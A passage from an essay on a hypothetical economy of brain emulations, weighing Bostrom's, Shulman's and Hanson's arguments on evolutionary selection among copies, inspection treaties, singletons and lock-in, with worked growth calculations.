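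Shulman suggests that copying could solve both problems. Suppose copies of Alice govern one state and copies of Bob govern another. They form inspection teams with members from each side and send them into both territories. The teams run inside a program that is designed to protect them from tampering and whose code anyone can read. All the members see the same information. Each has an independent way to alert the world to a violation, but messages must be short and public so that nobody can hide secrets in them. The teams regularly return to their saved states and forget what they saw. Alice can therefore let a copy of Bob examine her weapons laboratories without teaching the rest of Bob's side how to attack them.

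This proposal does not require full superorganisms, because the inspectors only have to accept a reset and stay loyal to their own side for a short time. Hanson already expects this of the short-lived copies that inspect confidential papers. So even if he is right that shared values would not produce a world-sized organisation, many separate organisations could still bind themselves together through inspection.

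Inspection could also be affordable. Giving every emulation one subjective hour of inspection per subjective day would require about 4 per cent as much hardware as the population itself. But where wages barely cover costs, that expense could ruin workers competing with others outside the treaty, so the signatories would want everyone to join.

Technical trust is harder to establish. Public code is no protection if the host has altered the chips that run it, so both sides would have to build or check the hardware together. They would also need to examine each inspector's saved state, since one side could train its copies to raise a false alarm as an excuse for war. The teams would miss a hidden computer outside the inspected area unless they could also track chip production and power use.

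Even if inspection worked perfectly, the parties would still have to agree on terms. A power that expects to be ten times stronger next month has little reason to accept a treaty based on its strength today, and its rivals have little reason to wait. Agreement is most likely when nobody knows who will make the next breakthrough, or when each side can still seriously harm the other.

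## Evolutionary pressure when no one controls the whole

If neither conquest nor treaty unites the competing clans and governments, nobody can decide for the whole economy which minds multiply. Through selection, the types of mind that gain copies or hardware faster will make up a growing share of the population, whether or not anyone wants them to. Bostrom and Shulman both fear that this would remove much of what people value. Whether they are right depends on how fast selection works and which traits it favours.

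### Variation, inheritance and unequal growth

Selection needs individuals that differ, copies that resemble their originals, and differences that affect how fast a type multiplies.

Inheritance would be stronger among emulations than among animals. A child gets half of each parent's genes and none of their training, but a copy gets everything, including a skill the original learned that morning. Lineages would also grow at different rates, because some people would willingly make a million copies of themselves while others would refuse to make one, and some would earn more than others on the same hardware.

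Variation is less certain, because computers can copy without errors, so emulations need never mutate as genes do. Bostrom points out that an emulation's owner could check a copy against the original several times before running it. If the check compares a 256-bit summary of each file, a randomly damaged copy has about a one in 10^77 chance of passing.

But minds also change after copying, as they learn, mature and pick up ideas from one another. Improving one mental ability may have unexpected effects on the rest, and so may combining parts of different minds. Bostrom thinks only a completely static society could prevent all of this. It would have to ban individual experiments and any reorganisation of social life, and he considers such a world undesirable in itself.

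Exact copying would also preserve the differences among the people first emulated. Bostrom assumes that at least some people alive today would become emulations if they could, make many copies, and gladly give up leisure to make more. Their copies would be just as willing. Selection would therefore continue even with error-free copying, until the fastest-growing of the original types had displaced the others.

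An individual emulation could protect its values with what Bostrom calls a safety pact. Before altering itself, it makes an unaltered copy and authorizes that copy to reverse the change within a set time. This would catch many changes the earlier self would have disliked. But such pacts are voluntary. If an alteration makes emulations work longer and care less about anything else, those without a pact will keep it and outgrow those whose unaltered copies reverse it.

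### How long a takeover takes

Suppose two types grow at steady rates r1 and r2. After a time t, the ratio of their numbers is the starting ratio multiplied by

e^((r1 − r2)t)

In an economy that doubles every month, an ordinary type grows at a rate of 0.69 a month (the natural logarithm of 2). A type that starts at 1 per cent of the population is outnumbered 99 to 1, so it reaches half the population when the formula equals 99, which happens when (r1 − r2)t is about 4.6. If it grows 10 per cent faster than the rest, the rates differ by 0.069 and it reaches half in about 66 months. If it grows twice as fast, it takes about 6.6 months.

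| Growth advantage | Time from 1% to half | Share after 1 year | Share after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55 years | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 66 months | 2.3% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 27 months | 7.5% | 39% |
| 50% | 13 months | 39% | 98% |
| 100% | 6.6 months | 98% | over 99.99% |

Hanson expects the era to last a year or two, so a type with a 10 per cent advantage would still be a small minority at the end. Emulations would hardly notice the type spreading, because a career of 100 subjective years at a thousand times human speed takes about five weeks, and in that time its share would rise from 1 per cent to 1.09 per cent.

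The scope for selection depends on how many times the economy doubles during an era, so faster growth would not increase it. If output doubled every week, the same takeover would take 66 weeks instead of 66 months, but an era of 12 to 24 doublings would last only three to six months. Hanson estimates that past eras had about ten doublings at most.

Large differences in growth do have time to matter. The gap between doubling every month and not growing at all is also 0.69, so people willing to copy themselves would overtake those who refuse about as quickly as in the bottom row. Everyone else gets little protection from a fast-growing type being rare at first. A type that starts as one in a billion and grows twice as fast as the rest needs 30 months to reach half the population, only four and a half times as long as a type that starts at 1 per cent.

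### Outbidding rivals for hardware

The formula assumes that the slower type keeps growing, but it may not be able to when wages barely cover the cost of hardware. This is why a small productivity advantage matters so much in Shulman's argument about superorganisms.

Workers pay for more copies with the income left after their own running costs. The table compares an ordinary worker with one who is 5 per cent more productive, when hardware costs $1 an hour.

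| Ordinary wage | Ordinary worker has left | Better worker has left | Better worker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $3.00 | $3.20 | 7% |
| $2.00 | $1.00 | $1.10 | 10% |
| $1.10 | $0.10 | $0.155 | 55% |
| $1.00 | nothing | $0.05 | no limit |

If both spend everything they have left on new copies, the last column is also the difference in their growth. A 5 per cent advantage in productivity hardly matters while wages are four times the running cost, but it determines who survives once wages fall to that cost.

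Once the better workers have bid hardware rents up to $1.05 an hour, how fast they take over depends on how often leases come up for renewal. If a tenth of leases come up each day and the better workers win every one, their share of the hardware rises from 1 per cent to half in about six and a half days. With a growth advantage of 5 per cent and no outbidding, that would take 11 years.

Ownership slows the process. An emulation that owns its hardware pays no rent, but for every hour it works for $1, it gives up the $1.05 in rent it could have charged a better worker. It can continue this way indefinitely, but it will get richer more slowly than an owner who stops working and rents out the machine. A worker can also be safe because its rivals' advantage is in another trade.

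Ordinary workers might survive by adopting whatever traits make their rivals more competitive, but those traits would then spread through the whole population. Shulman is particularly worried about alterations that raise output but carry some risk of insanity or changed values. If those who refuse can't pay for their hardware, competition could force nearly everyone to accept the risk. After many rounds of this, he thinks, the population might be one that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless.

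### All work and no fun

One such result is Bostrom's "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, in which the workers have lost humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and the other things that people enjoy for their own sake. Their lives consist of "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. They may still be conscious, unlike in his other scenario, where emulations outsource their mental abilities until no conscious mind is left.

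He gets there in four steps:

1. People enjoy these activities because the inclination to pursue them helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce.
2. Emulations would live in such different conditions that the same inclinations might no longer help.
3. An inclination that uses time or hardware and brings in nothing makes its owner slower to multiply.
4. If nobody intervenes, types without the inclination gradually replace types with it.

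Suppose an emulation could work 12 hours a day but spends one of them on music. If the music does nothing for its work, the emulation needs 9 per cent more hardware for each hour worked, which is a larger handicap than the 5 per cent in the example above. But if an hour of music keeps it from making mistakes in the other 11, the handicap may disappear. The third step therefore has to be checked for each activity and each kind of job. Bostrom argues only that nobody has good grounds for ruling the scenario out, not that it will happen.

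The change from foraging to farming is a partial precedent. According to Hanson, farmers worked harder than foragers at duller tasks and spent less time on music and art. Farming still spread, partly because denser populations won wars. Yet farmers, most of whom lived close to subsistence, kept singing and telling jokes for about ten thousand years. This suggests that poverty and competition reduce play without eliminating it, at least in people whose brains nobody can edit.

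### Present behaviour as an exception

Bostrom argues that people today can face plenty of competition and still have fun because they are out of evolutionary equilibrium. Their inclinations evolved under older conditions and don't maximise the number of their descendants now. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to every sperm bank that would accept him. Hardly anyone wants this, and couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support.

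Bostrom expects that people would evolve a direct desire for offspring, or a strong dislike of birth control, if technology and society stayed as they are for long enough. Such attitudes might spread through culture sooner. He cites the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control and whose women averaged nine children when demographers studied them in the 1950s.

Biology limits how fast even the people who most want to multiply can do so, and emulation removes that limit. A group whose couples each have nine children grows 4.5-fold every generation. If 50,000 people kept that up and lost no members while the rest of the population stayed at eight billion, they would outnumber everyone else after eight generations, or more than two centuries. An emulation's copies are adults from the start, so 50,000 emulations that doubled daily would pass eight billion in 18 days, provided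 they could get the hardware.

Hanson makes a similar claim in *This is the Dream Time*, an essay on how our distant descendants will see the present. He thinks they will be struck by how much our lives are dominated by "consequential delusions", false beliefs and values that work against survival and reproduction. Our ancestors also had many false beliefs, but these rarely harmed them much. Modern people are rich enough to act on false beliefs and still live long, happy lives.

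Hanson gives three reasons for the change. Living conditions now shift faster than genes or customs can adapt. People have weak defences against food, drugs, entertainment and propaganda that are much more tempting than anything their ancestors encountered. Wealth also lets them spend more on impressing one another. He expects the dream time to end because growth must eventually slow. People would then live near subsistence again and behave in ways that suit their surroundings. An emulation economy would be a step in that direction, with lower incomes, less leisure and better-adapted behaviour.

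Hanson and Bostrom largely agree about the mechanism but judge the result differently. Bostrom values what the process might destroy and treats its loss as a catastrophe even if the economy thrives. Hanson thinks people exaggerate how bad life near subsistence was for foragers and farmers. He expects most emulations to be glad to exist, because they would be capable people who love their work and remember plenty of leisure.

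The two judgements partly concern different populations. Hanson describes minds close to human ones, early in the era. Bostrom asks where selection would lead if it continued, and contented workaholics could be a stage on the way to his scenario. Hanson does not claim that well-adapted behaviour must be good for the world. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written almost 15 years after the essay, he admits that he had not thought much about how hard and painful a return to such behaviour might be.

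### Two ways to be outcompeted

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and the pursuits that people value for their own sake. Rivals could outcompete them in two ways. Eudaemonic agents could lose their resources and die out, as an animal species does when a more efficient one moves into its habitat. Or they could survive, perhaps without any fall in their numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero.

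Suppose that eudaemonic agents start as 99 per cent of an economy's population and double in number every month, while their rivals double twice a month. After two years there are 17 million times as many eudaemonic agents as at the start, but they make up only about 0.0006 per cent of the population, even though nobody has taken anything from them.

Bostrom considers even this a disaster, because the rivals use up matter, space and sunlight that could have supported better lives. Whether he is right depends on how close the economy is to its limits. While everyone can still build more hardware, the rivals' growth takes little away from eudaemonic agents. Once all the accessible energy has an owner, the energy that the rivals hold is unavailable for any other use, and eudaemonic agents will never have more than a 0.0006 per cent share.

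Emulations that depend on wages would be more likely to disappear, because they would have no assets to live on if their wages didn't cover their rent. Those with assets would be more likely to suffer the milder loss, a falling share of wealth. This happens to the biological humans in Hanson's scenario, even as they grow richer. Bostrom doubts that such a position is secure in the long run, because the more efficient majority might eventually take what the minority owns.

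### Play and art as display

Some apparently wasteful traits have long survived strong competition. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a healthy bird can bear, so it reliably signals health. Human art, jokes, sport and expensive parties may work in a similar way. If emulations also needed to prove their qualities, competition might preserve play, and perhaps consciousness.

Bostrom finds this possible but gives three reasons for doubt:

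- Many displays in nature evolved to attract mates, and emulations reproduce by copying.
- Advanced minds may have cheaper ways to prove what they are. Lenders already trust a bank statement more than a Rolex.
- A costly display may have no value in itself. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

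Inspecting workers would be especially cheap in an economy of emulations. At $1 a subjective hour, an employer could test one copy for a subjective week for $168 and learn about every other copy made from the same saved state. If a million copies each spent an hour a day writing poetry to impress employers, it would together cost them $365 million a subjective year.

A clan that hands over a copy for inspection, however, risks having it stolen. Where clans don't trust each other or a common auditor, a public performance may be a safer way to show ability, since it doesn't require handing over a copy. Display could therefore last longest between rival clans, which might keep a few brilliant poets as advertisements while most of their members wrote no poetry.

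### Investing first and spending later

Agents with generous values don't have to act on them immediately. They could put everything into growth, as their rivals do, and turn to good lives when growth is no longer worthwhile. The two types would then grow at the same rate, so by the formula above their shares would not change.

Competitors might be able to provide for good lives while losing very little speed, and this is clearest in space colonisation, where the fear of evolutionary pressure is greatest. Shulman warns that competing colonisers might evolve to spend nearly everything they find on spreading faster, leaving nothing for worthwhile lives. But a self-copying space probe must already carry an enormous store of designs and star charts. Instructions to produce good lives once the race is over might add a billionth to that store and slow the probe by perhaps one part in a trillion.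 Over ten billion light years, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind a probe without those instructions.

The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the colonisers can't spread for ever. This handicap of a trillionth would therefore matter far less than differences in luck, though it would eventually decide the outcome if the spread never ended. If the two types started out equal, about half of the accessible resources would go to good lives.

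An economy of emulations is a harder test, because a clan that spends on enjoying life quickly falls behind its competitors. In an economy that doubles every month, a clan that spends a tenth of its income on pleasures and invests the rest grows at nine tenths of the full rate. After two years, it has 19 per cent of the wealth of a clan that invested everything.

A clan that delays leisure, however, loses less than it might seem. When a population doubles every month, its members live about half of their combined time in the last month. A clan that worked without a break until then and relaxed for that month would give up only about half of its total enjoyment.

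The patience this requires is much easier to program into a space probe than to find in people. Two years at a thousand times human speed is 2,000 subjective years of self-denial, and the workers who practise it would be learning and changing all that time. A clan could store an unaltered member and wake it at the end to decide how to spend the money, if the later members still felt bound to obey it.

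A clan would also have to know when the race was over. Colonisers can see the last reachable galaxies fill up, but a clan could not be sure the race had ended when growth stopped, because the economy might be about to switch to a new, faster way of growing. A clan that relaxed a month too early would enter the next era half as rich as its rivals and would have to defend its wealth against neighbours that had not relaxed.

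Patience also fails if the wish to play itself makes a worker less productive. A worker who ignores a desire for music all day may do slightly worse than one who has no such desire, and where wages only just cover costs, a slight difference is enough to leave the worker unable to cover them. Bostrom foresees a related outcome, in which some eudaemonic agents survive only by permanently suppressing their inclinations.

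### Competition as a source of values

Competition also produced the kind of minds Bostrom fears losing. Humans evolved affection, curiosity and a sense of fairness under pressure at least as harsh as anything in his scenario. If those traits helped humans compete, similar pressure might preserve them, or even create them again in other minds.

Nature offers some evidence that strong competition doesn't reduce everything to a single type. Plankton live close to subsistence in an ocean that is much the same for long distances, yet they include a great many species. An organism that uses energy for one ability has less for others, so different species do well at different things. Each species also creates opportunities for others that eat it, infect it or live on its waste.

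One of the main causes is what biologists call frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's growth rate depends on how common it is. In the earlier formula, the difference r1 − r2 was constant, so the faster type kept gaining. Suppose instead that the difference starts at 0.07 a month when the faster type is rare and shrinks steadily to zero as that type approaches half the population. The type then levels off at half. Something like this would happen among emulations, because a clan that makes many copies for one trade lowers its own wages there.

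Diversity alone would not save much, though. An economy could contain thousands of kinds of specialist, none of whom ever enjoys anything.

Cooperation is a better reason for hope. A group whose members help each other can defeat individuals who don't, so competition between groups favors kindness and loyalty within them. Anger at cheats also helps, because it deters cheating. Play and curiosity lead young animals to explore and learn. On this view, most of what people call values are rules of thumb that sustain cooperation, and many social mammals have the beginnings of them.

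Such values evolve only among parties roughly equal in power, because otherwise the strongest has no need to cooperate. The parties must also be able to gain from trade, communicate well, deal with each other repeatedly and remember how each behaved. Cheating has to be possible but controllable. The parties' foresight must also be limited, since anyone who could calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them would have no use for a rule against it.

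### Which conditions emulations would meet

Emulated clans could, for a while, be equal enough that none could ignore the others. Among a thousand equal-sized clans, one would have to outweigh the other 999 combined to ignore them, because they could unite against it. If it grew 10 per cent faster than they did, it would need 100 months, far longer than Hanson's era. If it grew twice as fast, it would need ten months, and the balance would fail before the era ended.

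Repeated dealings are also likely. Suppose that cheating a partner brings in $5 once but costs $1 in lost trade at every later dealing the two would have had. Honesty pays if the cheat could expect more than five later dealings, which requires more than a five-in-six chance that each dealing leads to another. A clan that trades with the same partners every subjective day easily meets this standard, even if the whole economy will last only a year or two, because the chance that the economy ends on any particular subjective day is less than one in 300,000.

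A copy that lives for an hour may never meet the same partner twice, so it has reason to be honest only if it cares about its clan's reputation or if the clan checks on it. Since most of Hanson's emulations are short-lived copies, good conduct would depend heavily on what the clan chose to copy.

Clans would gain a lot from trade while hardware doubled every month, because one clan could expand without pushing out another. Near a limit on energy or space, an extra copy for one clan would mean one fewer for someone else, so clans would gain less from cooperating.

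Emulations would think like people, so their foresight would be limited at first, but they could buy much more thinking. For $1,000, a trivial expense when millions of dollars are at stake, a clan could have a lawyer spend a thousand subjective hours working out whether to break a contract, and get the answer in an hour of clock time. Clans might then still trust each other out of habit in small everyday dealings, but rely on calculation in large ones.

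Better monitoring could have a similar effect. If clans could test each other's copies so thoroughly that nobody got away with a lie, they would cooperate more than people do now. They would also have less use for honesty as a virtue, or for anger at dishonesty, and selection would no longer preserve either.

Even where all the conditions held, they would favour some human values much more than others. Loyalty and fairness help groups work together. Curiosity helps researchers and managers, who must keep learning, but is of little use to a copy that will end within the hour. The conditions would protect music and idle conversation only to the extent that these kept teams together or workers rested. Biological humans would gain least, because they would be too slow and weak for clans to need their cooperation.

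Emulations would inherit affection and fairness from their human originals and could keep these traits for as long as cooperation was rewarded. If employers edited the traits out to save a few per cent on hardware, they would be very unlikely to evolve again before the era ended. They originally took many thousands of generations to evolve, and a two-year era has room for only about 67.

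## Evolutionary pressure under central control

Bostrom's remedy for these losses is to change which types of mind multiply fastest. He argues in the same paper that only a singleton, a power without rivals, could do this for long. He reasons that if competition, left alone, favours types that give up consciousness or everything they enjoy for its own sake, somebody must arrange for eudaemonic agents, which keep both, to do at least as well somewhere in the economy. This arrangement reduces output, so a power that adopts it grows more slowly than any rivals that don't, and can't keep it up against them in the long run.

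Bostrom sees no strong reason to accept or reject the first supposition. The later steps can be tested separately, because they depend on how much the arrangement costs and how long a slower power can survive.

### Changing the rewards

The first emulations would already include some unwanted types, so preventing new ones from appearing would not be enough. Bostrom sees no way to remove the existing ones from the population that is both practical and ethical. Laws against building AI with goals hostile to human values might help, but only as a supplement.

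Laws and institutions already affect who can multiply. For example, a rule that every copy must receive an endowment favours people who save. Bostrom proposes using such rules deliberately. One option is to ban emulations from outsourcing their mental abilities, but a tax would waste less. Suppose outsourcing saves 2 cents an hour on one job and 30 cents on another. A ban would lose both savings, a total of 32 cents an hour. A tax of 10 cents an hour would return only the first job to whole minds, so the economy would lose 2 cents an hour, and the revenue from the second job could subsidise eudaemonic agents.

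The tax needn't cover every part of the economy. Bostrom thinks many agents without consciousness would be harmless or useful, as other species are to humans. If they increased total wealth tenfold while the eudaemonic agents' share fell from all of it to a fifth, the eudaemonic agents would be twice as rich as before. Only types of agent that shrink the resources available to eudaemonic agents would need restraining.

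A subsidy itself selects for whatever passes the official test. If a mind qualifies by playing music for an hour a day, the cheapest way to qualify may be to play the notes without enjoying them. The problem is worst for consciousness, because there is no agreed test for it. The tax rate would also have to keep up with technology. If a new design raised the saving on the first job from 2 cents to 12, a tax of 10 cents would no longer protect whole minds in that job.

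### Why a free market might not be enough

People who value eudaemonic lives could spend their own money on them. Governments today don't usually tax investment just to make people enjoy themselves more. Bostrom gives three reasons why private spending might fail here.

The first is theft by powerful agents without eudaemonic aims, who could seize property in a coup, take it in many small raids, or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but they would be less productive, so Bostrom expects them to lose more from theft than they gained. Even perfect courts would not protect resources that nobody owns yet, such as those in space, and the faster types would reach these first.

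Values may also change. If one in a thousand eudaemonic agents lost their eudaemonic values each subjective year and none regained them, 14 per cent would be left after 2,000 subjective years, which is two calendar years at the typical speed. To prevent this decline, at least as many agents would have to gain eudaemonic values as lost them.

The third reason is that the survival of eudaemonic agents may be a public good, one that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Suppose a million people each value that survival at $1,000, and a conservation fund would need $100 from each. Everyone would be $900 better off if all paid. But one person's $100 is a millionth of the fund, so each person has a reason to keep the money.

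Ordinary governments already use taxes to pay for public goods, so the third problem doesn't by itself require a singleton. Theft is harder to deal with because the thief may be another government or a group stronger than the courts.

### A detour through war

Theft on a large scale could become a general war for resources. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents would die out in such a war, as the less efficient of two species competing for the same resources might, because they can make alliances. He expects shifting coalitions that include both eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents, rather than two sides divided by their values.

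Advanced minds might also be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance and prove the commitment, perhaps by letting others scan them. Rival coalitions would then bargain for uncommitted members while it was still unclear which coalition would win. Eudaemonic agents who joined the winning side on good terms could be safe indefinitely, since no member could later break the agreement.

This would protect only agents worth recruiting. Biological humans could offer a coalition most of the world's capital at the start of the era, but much less once their share had fallen. The war would also waste wealth and lives, and Bostrom has to assume that nobody uses a weapon that could kill everyone. The winning alliance would be a kind of singleton, so he regards the war as a destructive way to reach a result that the parties could have reached by agreement.

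### Countries that regulate alone

Shulman applies the argument to national laws. A country could prohibit superorganisms, or the experiments that produce them, though it might need emulated police to enforce the ban. If another country allowed superorganisms and they were more productive, its economy would grow faster. Other countries would then have to drop their rules or risk domination by the less regulated one, which could spread its values by trade or force.

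If two countries start with economies of equal size, but the regulated one doubles every four weeks and the unregulated one every three, the unregulated economy will be 20 times larger after a year. By then the difference in growth rates will have decided the balance of power, while a human legislature would need several sessions to debate it.

Bostrom adds that governments that expect rivals to overtake them may cut eudaemonic spending at once, before they fall behind. In the earlier calculations, selection was often too slow to change much in a two-year era, whereas fear of selection can change spending much faster. But governments that can foresee the danger also have a reason to negotiate with one another before any of them has pulled ahead.

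### How much a regulating power could afford

A power that loses ground isn't necessarily conquered. Suppose it spends a fraction k of the income it could have invested, and so grows at (1 − k) times its rivals' rate. If it starts R times as large as its rivals combined, then after they have doubled T times it is

R × 2^(−kT)

times as large as they are. If it can hold off a force up to D times its own size, it remains safe as long as k is no more than log₂(R × D) / T.

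With monthly doubling, a three-month lead makes a power eight times larger than its rivals. A possible value for D comes from Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can bombard Seoul. The table shows the largest share of investable income that a power could give up.

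| Starting size relative to rivals | Largest force it can hold off | Over 12 doublings | Over 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Its own size | 0% | 0% |
| 8 times larger | Its own size | 25% | 12.5% |
| Equal | 20 times its size | 36% | 18% |
| 8 times larger | 20 times its size | 61% | 31% |

A well-defended power could therefore spend nearly a fifth of its investable income on good lives throughout a two-year era, even without a lead. This share shrinks towards zero as T grows, so Bostrom's conclusion holds in the very long run. But T cannot grow for ever on one planet, and once all powers have stopped growing, survival depends on defence rather than on growth rate.

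The calculation also assumes that rivals waste nothing. If owners in a rival country spend 10 per cent of their investable income on luxuries, a regulating power can spend the same share on subsidies without falling behind. But investors might move their capital to the faster economy, which would raise the cost of regulation. Deterrence would also be weaker against a power made up of superorganisms that were more willing to accept heavy losses.

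Assadi accepts that many countries today keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as strict limits on nuclear energy. He argues that they can do so because people live far above subsistence and because technology changes too quickly for any one set of institutions to displace the rest, but that these conditions may not last. An emulation economy would remove the first condition by pushing wages down. The second would remain while output doubled every month, but would disappear if technology later stagnated.

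### What a singleton would have to control

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gives a singleton two essential powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. Even a moral code would qualify if its followers could detect cheats and favoured one another strongly enough to make everyone else join. A singleton might interfere very little in daily life.

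Even without external rivals, a singleton's ministries, police forces and contractors would compete for budgets, and those best at obtaining money would grow whether or not they served the singleton's purposes. Suppose one agency starts with 1 per cent of the total budget, and its funding grows by 10 per cent relative to the others' in every budget round. It would have half the total after about 48 rounds. If emulated officials ran at a thousand times human speed and set budgets once per subjective year, this would take less than 18 days.

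The singleton therefore has to regulate its own institutions as well as the economy. It could limit the size of agencies, replace their staff from saved states, or have several agencies inspect one another. Shulman imagines a trusted copy watching each of the other residents. If the watchers ran at the same speed as the residents, they would double the hardware needed, and only a power without competitors could easily spare that much. Resetting the watchers to saved states would keep their loyalties from drifting, but it would not constrain whoever chose those states.

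Distance makes control harder. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give space colonists a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on, and could make its checks stricter as technology improved. If each generation of colonies had a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of defecting, the chance of at least one defection would reach half after about 700 generations. If the risk halved every generation, the total chance would always stay below one in 500. But if the risk fell more slowly, from one in 1,000 in the first generation to one in 2,000 in the second, one in 3,000 in the third and so on, a defection would eventually become almost certain, even though the risk per generation approached zero. A singleton might do better to postpone wide colonisation until its checks were good enough.

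Even complete control would not necessarily favour eudaemonic agents. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that blind natural selection tends to produce selfish organisms, while domesticated animals reproduce when they have traits their breeders want. Farmers have bred cattle to be docile, but also to give more milk than is good for their health.

Employers who choose which emulations to copy are breeding them. In a decentralised world, however, the employers are themselves subject to selection that no one controls. An employer who breeds for happiness at the expense of output loses business to one who breeds for output. A singleton could breed emulations without this pressure, so the result would depend on what its rulers wanted. They could breed for joy or curiosity, but rulers who mainly wanted to stay in power would breed for obedience.

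### Keeping institutions fixed

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that advanced AI could let an institution pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They think this would be technically feasible if most of the world's economic and military power supported the institution at the start. They don't predict that anyone will build such an institution, or claim that its values would be good.

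Past institutions changed partly because their founders died and later generations interpreted their laws differently. Assadi, who draws on this work, points out that digital minds don't have to age and that an institution could reset any mind whose goals had drifted. Emulations would add another safeguard, because officials who disagreed about what a constitution meant could restart stored copies of its authors and ask them.

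Digital storage can also be extremely reliable. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a file, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks. If it repairs every bit by majority vote, the chance of an error falls to about three in a trillion per bit. More copies in more places would reduce it further and protect against local disasters.

These safeguards work best against independent failures. A flaw shared by every copy of the guards could make them all fail at once, and an argument could persuade them all to rebel. New discoveries might raise questions the founders never considered, and stored copies of the founders might disagree after learning about them. A natural disaster could strike everywhere the institution had spread, or a powerful alien civilisation could arrive. Even without these events, usable energy would eventually run out.

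To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its average risk of failure below about 0.7 in a million per year. Emulations running at a thousand times human speed live through a billion subjective years in that time. If the danger comes from what the institution's members think and do, the risk per subjective year must be a thousand times lower for these emulations.

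No historical institution offers evidence of reliability on this scale. Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in for his claims about the importance of this century, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". A singleton that lasted only two years could still transform Hanson's economy by preventing unlimited copying throughout the era he describes. To prevent Bostrom's scenarios permanently, a singleton would have to last as long as the evolutionary pressure did.

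### The case against central control

Bostrom himself gives several objections to a singleton. The most serious is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. A failing state today may lose territory or influence to others, its people may leave, and foreign ideas may inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton would face none of these corrections. A singleton might also need expensive layers of bureaucracy, and an attempt to create one by force could start the war it was supposed to prevent. He therefore separates whether civilisation will eventually need a singleton from whether anyone should promote one now.

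Caplan's main concern is totalitarianism. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand, though he admits that this involves guesswork. The figure covers all futures, including those with no world government. If the chance of any world government forming were 25 per cent, the chance of such a government becoming lastingly totalitarian would be 20 per cent.

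In an earlier Econlib post (2005), he explained why such regimes have fallen by arguing that a totalitarian state survives only if it can find reliable successors to its leaders. While freer countries exist, the state must let future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what those leaders see may weaken their belief in the system. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries to compare it with. Emulation could remove the need for successors, because a ruler could live indefinitely or restart from a saved state.

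This solution has limits. If Hanson is right that minds lose flexibility within a few subjective centuries, a ruler running at the typical speed would have to retire after a few calendar months. A ruler running at human speed would stay flexible for longer, but the officials they depended on would have almost three subjective years each day to plan ways around them. A ruler restarted from a saved copy would regain flexibility but lose what they had learned since the save.

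Hanson worries more about decay. He argues that large, complex systems such as firms, empires and computer programs tend to become harder to adapt as they age, and that younger competitors now replace them. A world government would have no younger competitor to replace it. He has also warned that such a government could lead to a kind of collective suicide. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias extends this to failures resembling dementia, in which control becomes so stable that no further growth is possible, perhaps without the leaders realising that this is happening.

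The decay that Hanson fears could keep a government from remaining totalitarian for the thousand years that Caplan fears. Restoring an official from a saved state could renew the official's energy and loyalty, but it would not simplify laws and software that had grown more tangled since the state was saved. If the singleton then broke up, its parts would start competing again, possibly with better weapons than the powers it replaced had.

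The Cato Institute adds that a world government would leave people it harmed with no other country to move to, and would worsen voters' ignorance about policy. A singleton could reduce the lack of places to go by keeping different societies inside it, as Bostrom suggests, and an emulation could move between them as fast as the network could carry its data. But easy movement would let regions compete for the most profitable workers by weakening protections. The singleton would have to guarantee some rules everywhere while leaving enough variety to make moving worthwhile.

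### Treaties and rival blocs

Bostrom's choice between a singleton and defeat leaves out some intermediate arrangements. Assadi considers three ways to prevent what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. They are a world government, strong cooperation among separate powers, and defences so good that each power can ignore the competition. If all three are absent, he finds it difficult to see how anyone could prevent such a future. Assadi gives no estimate of how likely that is, but if each had an even chance, given that the previous ones had failed, the chance that all three fail would be one in eight.

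Cooperation without a ruler sometimes works. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered fishing spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They monitored the system themselves. Countries have also cooperated to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Emulation would be harder to control. A fisher who cheats only catches extra fish, but a hidden group of copies could earn enough to buy more hardware and make still more copies, and so grow rapidly.

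A treaty that only limited copying would raise wages but would not protect leisure. In the earlier example, a cap at 100 times the initial workforce gives an hourly wage of $5. Running an emulation costs $1 an hour, so a permit is worth $4 an hour. If permits are for sale, a worker who is 5 per cent more productive earns $5.25 and can offer $4.25 for one. Workers who spend time on music lose their permits to more productive workers, even though wages are five times the running cost. Giving each emulation a permit it could not sell would let it keep the surplus and choose how to use it. The treaty would then have to control who receives permits as well as how many there are.

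A few blocs could police one another if the rest were willing to unite against a cheat. Suppose all start equal and double every month, and one secretly breaks the rules and doubles 25 per cent more often. With three blocs, the cheat matches the other two combined after four months. With five, it takes eight months to match the other four. With only two, the cheat is ahead of its rival from the start. More blocs allow more time to respond, but they also give each bloc more reason to leave enforcement to the others.

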